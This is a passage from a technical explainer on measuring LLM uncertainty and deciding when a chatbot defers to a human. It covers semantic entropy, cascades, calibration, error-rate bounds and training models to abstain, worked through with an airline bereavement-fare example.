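3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "You must apply before you fly and attach a death certificate" entails "You must apply before you fly", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one, so they belong in different groups.

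The formula is

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. (The standard version weights answers by the probabilities the model gave them. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that simple shares can replace these when a provider hides the probabilities.)

Suppose that seven of ten replies tell the customer to apply before travel, two allow applications afterwards, and one denies that the airline has a bereavement fare. The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, for a total of 0.80 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Other splits of ten replies give:

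| Group sizes | Share of the largest group | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Entropy and self-consistency can rank questions differently. Ten answers that split 5 and 5 have lower entropy than ten that split 7, 2 and 1, although their most common answer has less support. If the two groups of five contradict each other, the airline would probably rather defer that question first.

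Entropy also describes the question, not the reply the customer will receive. If the chatbot sends one of the two replies that allow late applications, the entropy is still 0.80, though only a fifth of the samples support what the customer reads. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, separate scores for a question from scores for one answer to it. Comparing a specific reply with the other samples is a more sensible way to decide whether to send it. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) cites experiments in which such methods did better than other sampling-based methods.

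A small sample can miss a mistake. If the chatbot gives a certain wrong answer one time in ten, five samples will miss it 59 percent of the time, and ten samples will miss it 35 percent of the time. An entropy of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that the chatbot would always give the same answer. *SENECA* (2026) develops entropy estimates for small samples that account for answers the sample missed.

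Larger samples take more computation, and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* puts the overhead of semantic entropy at five to ten times the usual amount. One way to reduce this overhead is to train a probe on the model's hidden states to predict the entropy from a single pass.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) turns each answer into a list of numbers and groups answers whose lists are close together. Its results are competitive with those from grouping by entailment. As with grading by text similarity, an airline should check that the method separates "before you fly" from "after you fly".

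### How agreement compares with other signals

All these methods assume that consistent answers tend to be good ones. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) tested this assumption on eight datasets and found support for it in question answering, summarisation and writing database queries. Agreement was also the best-calibrated signal in Müller and colleagues' work and the best single signal in Althoubi's.

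Agreement among several answers isn't the best method everywhere. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that use only a model's text, on four models and four question sets, with five samples per question where a method needed them, and no method was best in all settings. Hybrids that combine several signals did well under most conditions.

BSDetector, a hybrid method, scores an answer by giving agreement a weight of 0.7 and the model's own verdict on the answer a weight of 0.3. The verdict counts as 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect". An answer with an agreement score of 0.70 therefore gets 0.79 if the model calls it correct and 0.49 if it calls it incorrect.

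Wang and Zhang's comparison used answers labelled right or wrong, so it doesn't show how well agreement predicts a grade.

### Agreement between different models

A model that has learned a false rule may repeat it in every sample. Asking different models might expose the error. Wang and Zhang cite work in which even a weaker second model added useful information.

*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) uses agreement among several small models to decide when to defer. Each model writes one reply, and the system selects the reply with the highest average similarity to the others. If that average is above a threshold, the system returns the reply. Otherwise, it sends the question to a larger model, usually Llama 3.1 70B, rather than to a person.

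For example, if replies A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.4, and B and C 0.5, then the average similarity to the other two replies is 0.65 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.45 for C. The system would return B at a threshold of 0.6 and defer at 0.8.

The experiments tested models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters on translation, summarisation, reading comprehension and trivia. Soiffer and colleagues tried four similarity measures. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, SBERT compares numerical representations of the texts, and BLEURT is a model trained to imitate human judgements of quality. BLEURT and SBERT worked better across tasks, though BLEU and ROUGE did slightly better on very short answers.

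The table compares the cascades' quality when each may use 40 percent of the larger model's computation. The rows use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Agreement between models | Best cascade using token probabilities | Larger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
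| French–English translation | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

The cascade matched or beat the larger model on two tasks, came close on summaries and did clearly worse on trivia. Most of the small models were bad at trivia, so they disagreed often, and their disagreements gave little information about which questions to defer.

Some of the benefit comes from choosing the best of several replies, which would raise quality even without deferral. A simpler test removed this effect by always keeping the reply of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and using a model a third of that size only to check for agreement. On German–French translation, this improved average quality over random deferral by 0.018, compared with 0.013 for the best token-probability signal. So a much weaker model can still help identify bad replies.

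The 40 percent figure doesn't apply to an airline that defers to employees, because it counts only computation. If computation is roughly proportional to model size, the three small models used for SQuAD take about 14 percent of the larger model's computation, and the rest of the 40 percent is enough for the larger model to answer about a quarter of the questions. That is little computation, but an airline would need many employees to answer a quarter of all customer questions.

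### Sending uncertain grades to teachers

Korthals and colleagues tested agreement among several answers as a way to decide when to defer to a person. Their system, SURE, grades students' answers and flags uncertain grades for a teacher, so the model's "answer" here is itself a grade. The data came from 46 graduate students who answered 130 programming questions in five assignments. Human graders had scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

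Three small models, gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, each graded every answer 20 times. The most frequent score became the grade, and its share of the gradings became the certainty. If 12 of the 20 gradings gave a score of 0.75, the certainty was 0.6. An ensemble pooled the gradings of all three models. Korthals and colleagues chose a certainty threshold of 0.7 on the first assignment and applied it unchanged to the other four.

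For each flagged answer, the simulation drew a score at random from those the human graders had already given, rather than having a teacher regrade it. The results therefore include human mistakes, which makes the simulation more realistic than one that assumes an expert who is always right.

On the four later assignments, 26 to 56 percent of students' overall grades from the ensemble fell within the range of the human graders' grades without review, and 84 to 91 percent did with it. Review also reduced the largest deviation from that range from 3.2 points to 0.4 on the Dutch ten-point scale. Grading with review took 26 to 58 percent less time than grading everything by hand.

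Single models saved more time than three pooled models but missed more errors. With gpt-oss-20b alone, teachers would have saved 78 to 87 percent of their time, but only 52 to 80 percent of overall grades fell within the human range. The model gave many wrong scores consistently enough to stay above the threshold. With three models pooled, some of these errors showed up as disagreements between the models.

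The benefit of voting also depends on what makes the samples differ. Voting helped gpt-4.1-nano more when it could sample from all possible tokens instead of only the most probable ones. Asking models to grade strictly or leniently, or shuffling the rubric, did not clearly improve grading, and translating the prompts into several languages made it worse.

These results probably overstate the system's performance. The human scores that replaced flagged grades also defined the correct score and the acceptable range, so review tended to move a grade towards that range regardless of which grades were flagged. Teachers using the ensemble also still had to do between 42 and 74 percent of the original work. A comparison with a random selection of the same size would have been useful, because regrading that much work should improve the results even if the flags were uninformative.

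### Sending uncertain prescriptions to specialists

In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between prompts instead of between random samples. Their system, MANANA, reads notes on children with epilepsy at Ugandan referral centres and predicts which of ten drugs, alone or in combination, the doctor will prescribe. The study had two groups of patients, one of 332 and one of 367.

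After each batch of training cases, the system compares its predictions with the doctors' prescriptions and revises its prompt, leaving the language model unchanged. Fifteen rounds on 50 patients produce a series of prompts, and the system keeps the five that do best on 20 other patients.

Each of the five prompts then yields three ranked drug regimens for a new visit, weighted 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04. The system averages these weights over the prompts, giving better prompts more influence. If five equally weighted prompts all include the same drug, four in their first regimen and one in its second, the drug's score is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11, or about 0.70. Visits with low scores would go to a specialist.

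| Visits kept by the system | Match with the doctor, first group | Match with the doctor, second group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

These figures imply that the less confident half contained about 83 percent of the mismatches in the first group and 90 percent in the second. A specialist with time for only half the visits could review that half and see most of the cases where the system's choice differed from the doctor's.

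The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the doctor's prescription, which may not have been the best treatment, and no specialist reviewed the deferred cases. It therefore can't show whether deferral would have helped patients. Rajesh and colleagues also chose the cut-offs after the fact, whereas a clinic would need to fix them in advance.

Another problem is that doctors often keep a patient on the same drugs. They left the regimen unchanged at 85 percent of second and third visits in the first group and 77 percent in the second group. When they changed it, the system's three suggestions included the right regimen only 39 percent of the time in the first group and 56 percent in the second. The cases where the system was most confident may include many in which it only had to predict that nothing would change.

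### When agreement misleads

Agreement among answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with five samples per question. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 compared with 0.060), but the AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.58. Probes on the model's hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.92.

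In the epilepsy study, neurologists reviewed the predictions of a model without the learned instructions and found errors that reflected Western prescribing habits rather than local practice. Ten samples from that model would probably reflect the same habits. Using several models helps only if their errors differ, which is unlikely if they all learned from the same outdated fare page.

The opposite failure occurs when a question has many good answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Katherine Ryan, who is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. If five replies to "What is her profession?" each name a different profession, the entropy is 1.61, the maximum for five samples, although every reply is correct.

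An airline customer who asks what to do after missing a connection might likewise get several different but useful suggestions. A fixed entropy threshold would send that question to an employee unnecessarily. The airline can correct for this by using past grades to estimate, for each type of question, how well agreement predicts the grade. Creative writing is an extreme case of a task with many good answers. Soiffer and colleagues point out that choosing the reply most similar to the others may favour generic text.

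Long answers can make measured agreement too high or too low. If ten replies share seven correct sentences and differ only in whether customers may apply after travel, a similarity score for the whole reply will be high, because the dangerous difference hardly affects it. A strict entailment test may put all ten replies in separate groups because each includes some harmless detail that the others omit. The entropy is then 2.30, however good the replies are.

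### Checking a long answer claim by claim

The obvious remedy is to measure agreement on each statement separately. In the simplest method that Bouchard and colleagues tested, a language model splits the reply into short factual claims. The system then samples more replies to the original question, and an entailment model estimates the probability that each sampled reply supports each claim. A claim's score is the average of these probabilities. If the entailment model gives yes-or-no judgements instead, the score is the share of sampled replies that support the claim.

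Here is how the scores might look for a reply about bereavement fares, checked against five samples:

| Claim in the reply | Samples that support it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The airline offers a reduced bereavement fare | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| The fare covers immediate family | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| Customers need a death certificate | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| Customers can apply after travel | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |

The average is 0.75, which might be high enough to send the reply. The score of 0.4 shows which sentence an employee should check.

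Bouchard and colleagues tested several such methods with five models on 500 requests for biographies and 400 for facts about science and geography. Another language model checked the claims against Wikipedia. The best method in each setting had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80 for separating true claims from false ones. Simple entailment was the best method or within 0.01 of it in every setting. Scoring whole sentences worked less well, with a maximum AUROC of 0.72, and sampling more than five replies improved the results almost not at all.

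The study also provides some of the missing evidence on graded answers, because it graded each reply by the share of its claims that were correct. On the biographies, the average entailment score correlated with this grade at 0.56 to 0.73, depending on the model. The correlation for the semantic entropy of the whole reply was 0.31 to 0.47 (with the sign reversed, so that higher means more confident). The science and geography questions were harder, and the models' best correlations there ranged from 0.37 to 0.62.

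Using the lowest claim score instead of the average worsened the predictions, because one doubtful claim is weak evidence of the share of correct claims in the rest. But an airline may care more about a single harmful error than about the share of correct claims. Bouchard and colleagues accept that the lowest score may suit high-risk uses for this reason.

A system can also remove doubtful claims before sending a reply. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the less certain half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the proportion of correct claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. A biography can still be useful after such cuts, but a reply about bereavement fares is of little use without the sentence on when to apply. The airline could instead defer only that claim to an employee, who would probably spend less time on it than on writing a whole reply, though the study didn't test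 this.

An early false claim in a reply can lead to further false claims, as it can in a reasoning trace. *IUQ* therefore adjusts a claim's score for unreliable claims earlier in the text, with less weight on those further back. Like every other agreement score, the adjusted score uses only what the model writes, so it can't catch a false rule that the model states consistently.

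## Setting thresholds and training models to defer

Suppose a draft reply about bereavement fares has an agreement score of 0.75. The airline can't compare this score with an employee's expected grade, because reviewers might usually give replies with that score a 0.9, or a 0.5. The airline has to convert the score into an expected grade, then choose the grade below which an employee takes over. Alternatively, a developer can train the chatbot to hold back weak answers.

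### From a score to an expected grade

Calibration methods learn the conversion from past replies that have both a score and a grade. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve:

expected grade = σ(a·s + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here s is the score, and the fit chooses a and b. If a = 4 and b = −2, a score of 0.75 corresponds to an expected grade of 0.73. Deferring is worth 0.75 in the airline example, so the question goes to an employee. (Researchers mostly fit the curve to right and wrong answers, but the same fit works for grades between 0 and 1.)

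Temperature scaling, a simpler method, divides the log-odds of a stated confidence by a constant. With a constant of 10, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.55, but no constant can bring it below 0.5. Shen showed that this makes some small models impossible to calibrate with this method. Qwen2.5 0.5B stated high confidence but answered only 22.4 percent of TruthfulQA questions correctly. After temperature scaling, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was still 28 percentage points, compared with 6 after Platt scaling.

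Isotonic regression fits a rising staircase instead of a smooth curve. In Shen's experiments, it calibrated about as well as Platt scaling, but it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, which left fewer places to put a threshold.

Calibration can't make a signal better at separating good replies from bad ones. A curve that always rises keeps the replies in the same order, so the airline has the same choices between coverage and error rate as before and learns only which cut-off to use.

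Calibrating confidence scores can greatly change how many questions a system answers at a fixed cut-off. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) filtered Qwen3-14B's trivia answers by their P(True) scores, using cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.85, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* With raw scores, the system answered 71.0 percent of the questions on average, and 35.7 percent of those answers were wrong. After Platt scaling on 500 other questions, it answered 20.2 percent, and 23.0 percent of those answers were wrong. At the 0.85 cut-off, it kept only two of 2,000 answers.

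The airline also has to fit the curve for its own chatbot and questions. In Shen's study, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.157 with one temperature for everything, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one for each combination of model and task.

### Costs or a tolerated error rate

Once the score is an expected grade, the cut-off is the employee's expected grade minus the cost of asking. Many organisations would find it easier to state a tolerated error rate, such as 5 percent of the replies they send. The airline would then keep replies from the highest score down for as long as the error rate stays within 5 percent.

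The two approaches can lead to different decisions, because a tolerated error rate is an average over all the kept replies, while the costs apply to each reply separately. Suppose half of the chatbot's replies have an expected grade of 0.95 and the other half 0.60. If the airline requires an average grade of at least 0.75, it can send every reply, since the average is 0.775. But deferring the weaker half would be worth 0.75 per question instead of 0.60. A tolerated error rate also doesn't account for how well the employees answer. If they do no better than the chatbot on the deferred questions, the airline can meet its target without reducing the errors customers receive, because its staff make them instead.

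### A small model, a large model and a human

With more than two answerers, a system needs several thresholds. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested a cascade with a small model (Llama 1B), a larger one (Llama 8B) and a human expert. To score an answer, a model judges whether it is correct, and a logistic curve fitted to only 100 examples calibrates the result. The fit is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible curves. Their average at a given score is the confidence, and their spread is the uncertainty. The system then applies three thresholds:

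- If the uncertainty about the small model's answer is too high, the question goes to the human.
- Otherwise, the small model's answer goes out if its confidence is high enough.
- If its confidence is too low, the larger model answers, and the question goes to the human only if the uncertainty about that second answer is too high.

The spread is a useful warning when there are so few calibration examples, but it doesn't measure the chance of an error. If all the plausible curves give the larger model's answer a 30 percent chance of being right, the spread is small and the published rule returns the answer. A hospital would want a doctor to see that question, so it would need a confidence threshold for the larger model too.

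The tests used multiple-choice questions on school science (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and medicine (MedQA and MedMCQA). The cascade worked best when the larger model checked the small model's answer, which costs less than writing a new one. With this method, the cascade gained 118 percent more accuracy per unit of extra computing cost than a complete switch to the larger model on ARC-Easy, and 38 percent more on ARC-Challenge. It had no clear benefit on the medical questions, where the differences were 6 percent for MedQA and −4 percent for MedMCQA, with standard errors of 9 to 10.

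In a second experiment, the system worked through 1,000 questions. After each deferral, it received the correct answer and used it to update its thresholds. Each error added 1 to the total loss, each question sent to the human added 0.1, and computation added a small amount. The cascade had a lower total loss than either model with its own human fallback on three of the four question sets, but its loss was not clearly lower on MedQA.

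No human took part in these experiments. Stored correct answers took the place of an expert who is never wrong, whereas a real doctor's mistakes would push the thresholds in the wrong direction. The system also received feedback only on the questions it deferred, so errors in the answers it sent went undetected. An airline could fix this by having reviewers grade a random sample of the replies it sends.

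Fanconi and van der Schaar also assume that every response is either correct or incorrect. For free-form replies, the airline would have to calibrate the scores to grades and add up the points lost instead of counting errors.

### Deferring before the large model runs

A cascade can save computation by passing a question its models are unlikely to answer correctly to a human before the large model tries it. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) compares this approach with cascades in which only the last model may abstain. With early abstention, each model before the last has one confidence score and two thresholds. If the small model's thresholds are 0.3 and 0.8, for example, the system returns its answer when its confidence is above 0.8, passes the question to the large model when it is between 0.3 and 0.8, and abstains when it is below 0.3.

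Early abstention can work because small and large models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose the large model would abstain on 30 percent of questions. If the small model flags a fifth of these in advance, and 80 percent of its flags are correct, the system skips the large model on 7.5 percent of all questions. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run, total cost falls by 6.75 percent, while the abstention rate rises only from 30 to 31.5 percent.

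Zellinger and colleagues chose the thresholds from about 300 examples per benchmark. For each pair of weights on computing costs and abstentions, they used an optimiser to search for the thresholds with the lowest weighted total of errors, computing costs and abstentions. Early abstention reduced this total by an average of 2.2 percent over six benchmarks, with results ranging from 2 percent worse to 7.3 percent better. The systems abstained 4.1 percent more often, cost 13.0 percent less and made 5.0 percent fewer errors.

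The reduction in computing cost would hardly matter to an airline. Suppose that before the change, out of every 1,000 questions, it deferred 200 and sent 50 worthless replies, and it paid $20 for computation. At $4 of an employee's time per question, 4.1 percent more deferrals cost about $33, while the cheaper computation saves $2.60, so the change pays for itself only through better replies. If a perfect reply is worth $40 more than a worthless one, avoiding 2.5 worthless replies is worth $100, provided employees answer those questions perfectly.

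A router chooses a model before any model has written an answer, so it avoids the cost of drafts that a cascade would discard. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, a router beat the best cascade on four of five datasets. This advantage matters less if the next answerer is a person, because a draft costs almost nothing compared with an employee's time.

### How far to trust a measured error rate

All these thresholds depend on a sample of past answers, and the airline's sample may contain unusually few errors. Suppose reviewers find 6 errors among the 300 past replies above some cut-off, an observed error rate of 2 percent. If the true rate were 3.9 percent, 300 replies would contain about 12 errors on average, but about one sample in twenty would contain 6 or fewer. The airline therefore can't rule out a true rate of 3.9 percent with 95 percent confidence. This figure is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson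 upper bound, calculated from the binomial distribution. If the airline has promised an error rate below 3 percent, it can't certify this cut-off.

A perfect record is also weak evidence if it is short. To certify an error rate below 5 percent, the airline needs at least 59 kept replies with no errors. To certify a rate below 2 percent, it needs at least 149 with no errors.

The bound of 3.9 percent is valid only for one cut-off chosen in advance. An airline will probably try 20 cut-offs and choose the lowest one that passes. Each bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low, and choosing this way makes it more likely that the chosen cut-off passed by luck. If the 20 tests were independent, the chance of at least one bound being too low could be as high as 64 percent. The real figure is smaller because the tests share many of the same replies. The simplest correction is to divide the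 5 percent by the number of cut-offs. Each bound must then hold with 99.75 percent confidence, which raises the bound for 6 errors in 300 from 3.9 to about 5.5 percent.

Another solution is to test the cut-offs in a fixed order, from the strictest to the most lenient, and stop at the first failure. The airline can end up with a bad cut-off only if the first one in the sequence whose true error rate is too high passes its test. That single test has at most a 5 percent chance of a false pass, so no further correction is needed.

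Shen applied the simple correction to eleven small models on two multiple-choice tasks, with 200 calibration questions for each task. At a tolerated error rate of 20 percent, only three of the 22 combinations of model and task had a cut-off that passed. At 10 percent none did, not even Qwen2.5 14B on science questions, which had an error rate of 8.1 percent on the test set. At that rate, a model would make about 16 errors on 200 questions, and the upper bound on its error rate would be about 12 percent even without the correction. The airline would need more than 600 graded examples to certify such a model at 10 percent.

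The calculation also assumes that future questions resemble the ones in the sample. If a strike brings in thousands of questions about rebooking, six errors on last month's questions are no evidence about the new ones, so the guarantee no longer holds. When Shen applied the thresholds from the science questions to TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20 percent limit. Llama 3.1 8B kept 96 percent of its answers and got about half of them wrong.

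Graded replies need a different formula, because a total loss of 6 points could come from six worthless replies or sixty slightly incomplete ones. Hoeffding's inequality works for any loss between 0 and 1. For 300 replies and 95 percent confidence, it adds √(ln 20 / 600), or 0.07, to the average loss, so an observed average of 0.02 gives an upper bound of 0.09. Formulas that account for how much the losses vary can give tighter bounds. The airline could ask reviewers to mark each reply as acceptable or not and use the binomial bound, but that would bring back the problems of a pass mark.

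### Guarantees of agreement with human judgments

The most thorough tests of such guarantees use judge models that compare two answers. The judge predicts which answer people would prefer, and the system keeps only the confident predictions.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used the binomial bound with the fixed order of tests. Their cascade starts with the small model Mistral-7B, passes difficult comparisons to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4, and abstains if none is confident enough. "Escalate" in the title refers to using a larger model. The researchers set the thresholds using 500 comparisons with human labels, aiming for a method that would meet its target for at least 90 percent of such calibration sets.

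On summaries of online posts, the target was 90 percent agreement with the human majority. Across 1,000 random divisions of the data, the method met this target 90.8 percent of the time and kept 55.7 percent of the comparisons. Jung and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge alone and chose the lowest threshold with an acceptable observed error rate, without allowing for chance. That kept 57.7 percent of the comparisons but met the target only 47.5 percent of the time. The correction for chance therefore made the method much more reliable and reduced coverage by only two percentage points.

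The target also held in more than 90 percent of trials when the calibration answers came from different chatbots than the test answers. This is encouraging, but switching chatbots is a much milder change than an airline strike.

Jung and colleagues then asked several people to label comparisons of chatbot answers. On average, 90 percent of them agreed with the majority on comparisons the system kept, and 82 percent did on those it rejected. If the system had sent the rejected comparisons to one person, the labels would have depended more on who that person was.

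Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, give a weaker guarantee that is easier to satisfy. They choose the most lenient threshold for which

errors − α × (number of kept judgments) ≤ −1

where α is the tolerated error rate. The −1 allows for the possibility that the next judgment is wrong. With 6 errors in 300 and a tolerance of 3 percent, the left side is 6 − 9 = −3, so the threshold passes. It failed under the binomial bound, which was 3.9 percent.

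The methods give different guarantees. SCOPE keeps the error rate within the tolerance on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. Jung and colleagues limit how often that happens. An airline has one calibration set and launches one chatbot, so it should prefer their guarantee if it can accept the lower coverage.

In SCOPE's tests with a 10 percent error limit, average error rates over 1,000 random splits were between 9.7 and 9.9 percent, so many individual splits probably exceeded the limit. Coverage depended on the judge and the task. On one benchmark of chatbot conversations, the smallest judge kept 25 percent of its judgments and the largest kept 54 percent. When the threshold was set without the correction, the error rate exceeded the limit in some cases and reached 12.4 percent in the worst one.

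Both guarantees cover a choice between two answers. An airline grading its chatbot's replies needs judgments of a single answer, which Badshah and colleagues leave to future work.

### Rewarding a model for holding back

In all these methods, the model writes its answer first and a separate rule decides what to do with it. A developer can instead train the model to abstain when its answer would be weak. Ordinary scoring discourages this. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

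*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target t in the question and scoring answers accordingly. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.8, a wrong answer costs 4 points. The model expects to gain 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 if it is 90 percent sure and to lose 0.5 if it is 70 percent sure. At 80 percent, answering and abstaining are equally good. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

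Abstaining earns 0 here because nobody else answers. For deferral, the reward should be the value of the expert's answer after costs. The airline could reward the chatbot with the grade of each reply it sends and with 0.75 for each question it hands over. Handing over then earns more on average whenever the expected grade is below 0.75. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a reward of this kind. The model can stop at any point in an answer to defer or refuse, and it then receives a fixed reward between 0 and 1. Like a fixed threshold, though, a fixed reward ignores how well the expert handles each question.

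Putting the penalty in the prompt may not be enough for the airline to skip the training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models at the time hardly responded to penalties in their instructions. Models can still have thresholds of their own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given no instruction about a threshold, abstained half the time when its calibrated confidence was about 77 percent (the closeness to the example's 80 percent is a coincidence).

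### Results from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. One such method, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that these rewards fix the threshold for answering at 0.5.

Changing the rewards should change a model's threshold for answering, but it may have little effect on how often the model answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, retrained models with TruthRL and set the reward for abstaining to −0.5, 0 or 0.5. The ideal confidence thresholds for answering are then 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the model trained with the highest reward should answer far fewer questions. On trivia questions, the three versions of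 Qwen2.5 7B answered 73.9, 72.7 and 72.7 percent. Answer rates varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards in eight of nine combinations of model and question set.

The way training compares responses may explain part of this. Terven and colleagues use the reward from the previous section multiplied by 1 − t, which doesn't change the best decision. At t = 0.8, a right answer earns 0.2 and a wrong one −0.8. If all the responses to a question are answers, a right one earns exactly 1 more than a wrong one whatever t is, so the model learns nothing about the threshold. If all the responses are abstentions, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the reward. The model learns when to abstain only from a mixture of answers and abstentions. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyses how such training collapses and finds that a common safeguard, a penalty for moving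 too far from the original model, can stop working at the same time.

Other experiments had more success. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, changing the penalty used in training changed how cautious the models were on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions. But a single model trained for many penalties did worse than separate models trained for one each.

Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. They compared four variants of the training, with three runs each, and found no clear difference in any of their planned comparisons. They also trained a selector, a separate copy of the model that learned from 8,000 answers to predict whether an answer is correct. This leaves the answering model unchanged. The table shows averages over the two test thresholds on 2,000 trivia questions, scored by the reward for each threshold.

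| Method | Questions answered | Errors among the answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.043 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 |

The selector's coverage also depended much more on the threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the selector's coverage fell from about 41 to 21 percent, while the best reinforcement-learning variant's fell by only two percentage points. The selector also took less time to train. Its three runs took under two hours, compared with almost 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs. These were small training runs on one machine, so a larger effort could still produce better results.

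The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. The two thresholds were meant to limit errors to 35 and 15 percent of the kept answers, but 46 and 34 percent were wrong. Always abstaining would have scored higher. The selector still ranked these answers better than P(True) did (AUROC 0.787 versus 0.648), but its calibration was fitted to the trivia questions and was too optimistic. An airline in this position could keep the selector and refit the calibration curve on a few hundred of its own graded replies.

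### Leaving the decision outside the model

TruthRL makes fewer errors than a confidence threshold on the original model when both answer the same number of questions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this is because TruthRL abstains on the right questions or because it has learned to answer better. The original model would have got wrong 84.3 percent of the questions TruthRL withheld and 84.6 percent of those withheld by a threshold on semantic entropy. The two methods were about equally good at choosing when to abstain, so TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

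If so, a developer could train the model only to answer correctly and leave abstention to a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, using a probe as the signal. At equal coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8 to 9 points lower than for two other methods that train abstention. The result against TruthRL isn't decisive, since the simpler method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons and was slightly worse on average for two of the three models. However, the simpler method lets developers adjust coverage, which TruthRL doesn't.

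The accuracy training made several of Llama 3.1 8B's own confidence signals less informative, but a probe fitted afterwards held up well.

Reinforcement learning can also improve the confidence signal while letting the user set the threshold. Earlier methods reward a model for stating a confidence near 1 when it is right and near 0 when it is wrong. The scores then tend to cluster at a few values, such as 0.8 and 0.9, which makes it hard to pick out the safest answers. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, instead compare answers to different questions. They sort a batch of answers by confidence and find the threshold that keeps the most answers without exceeding a tolerated error rate. Right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it earn a reward that grows with their distance from it. The training uses several error rates at once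 and also rewards varied confidence values.

For a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, this raised the share of questions it could answer with at most 5 percent of its answers wrong from 0.8 to 42.4 percent. A separate classifier reached 33.6 percent. When the model was trained on encyclopedia questions and tested on other subjects, the share rose from 12.3 to 23.6 percent. These figures are somewhat optimistic for real use, because the evaluation picks the best threshold using the correct answers to the test questions. An airline would have to choose its threshold from past replies and allow for chance variation in them.

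### When the expert or the costs change

If the airline moves customer support to a new team whose replies score 0.75 on average instead of 0.85, and the penalty for asking stays at 0.10, deferring is now worth 0.65. The chatbot should therefore answer more questions itself. How much work this adjustment takes depends on where the system stores the old value of deferring.

| Method | New costs | New expert |
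|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on a calibrated grade | Recalculate the cut-off | Grade the new expert's replies, then recalculate |
| Certified cut-off for a tolerated error rate | Choose a new tolerance and repeat the test | The guarantee still holds, but the tolerance may no longer make sense |
| Deferral function trained on the expert's losses | Retrain the function | Grade the new expert's replies, then retrain |
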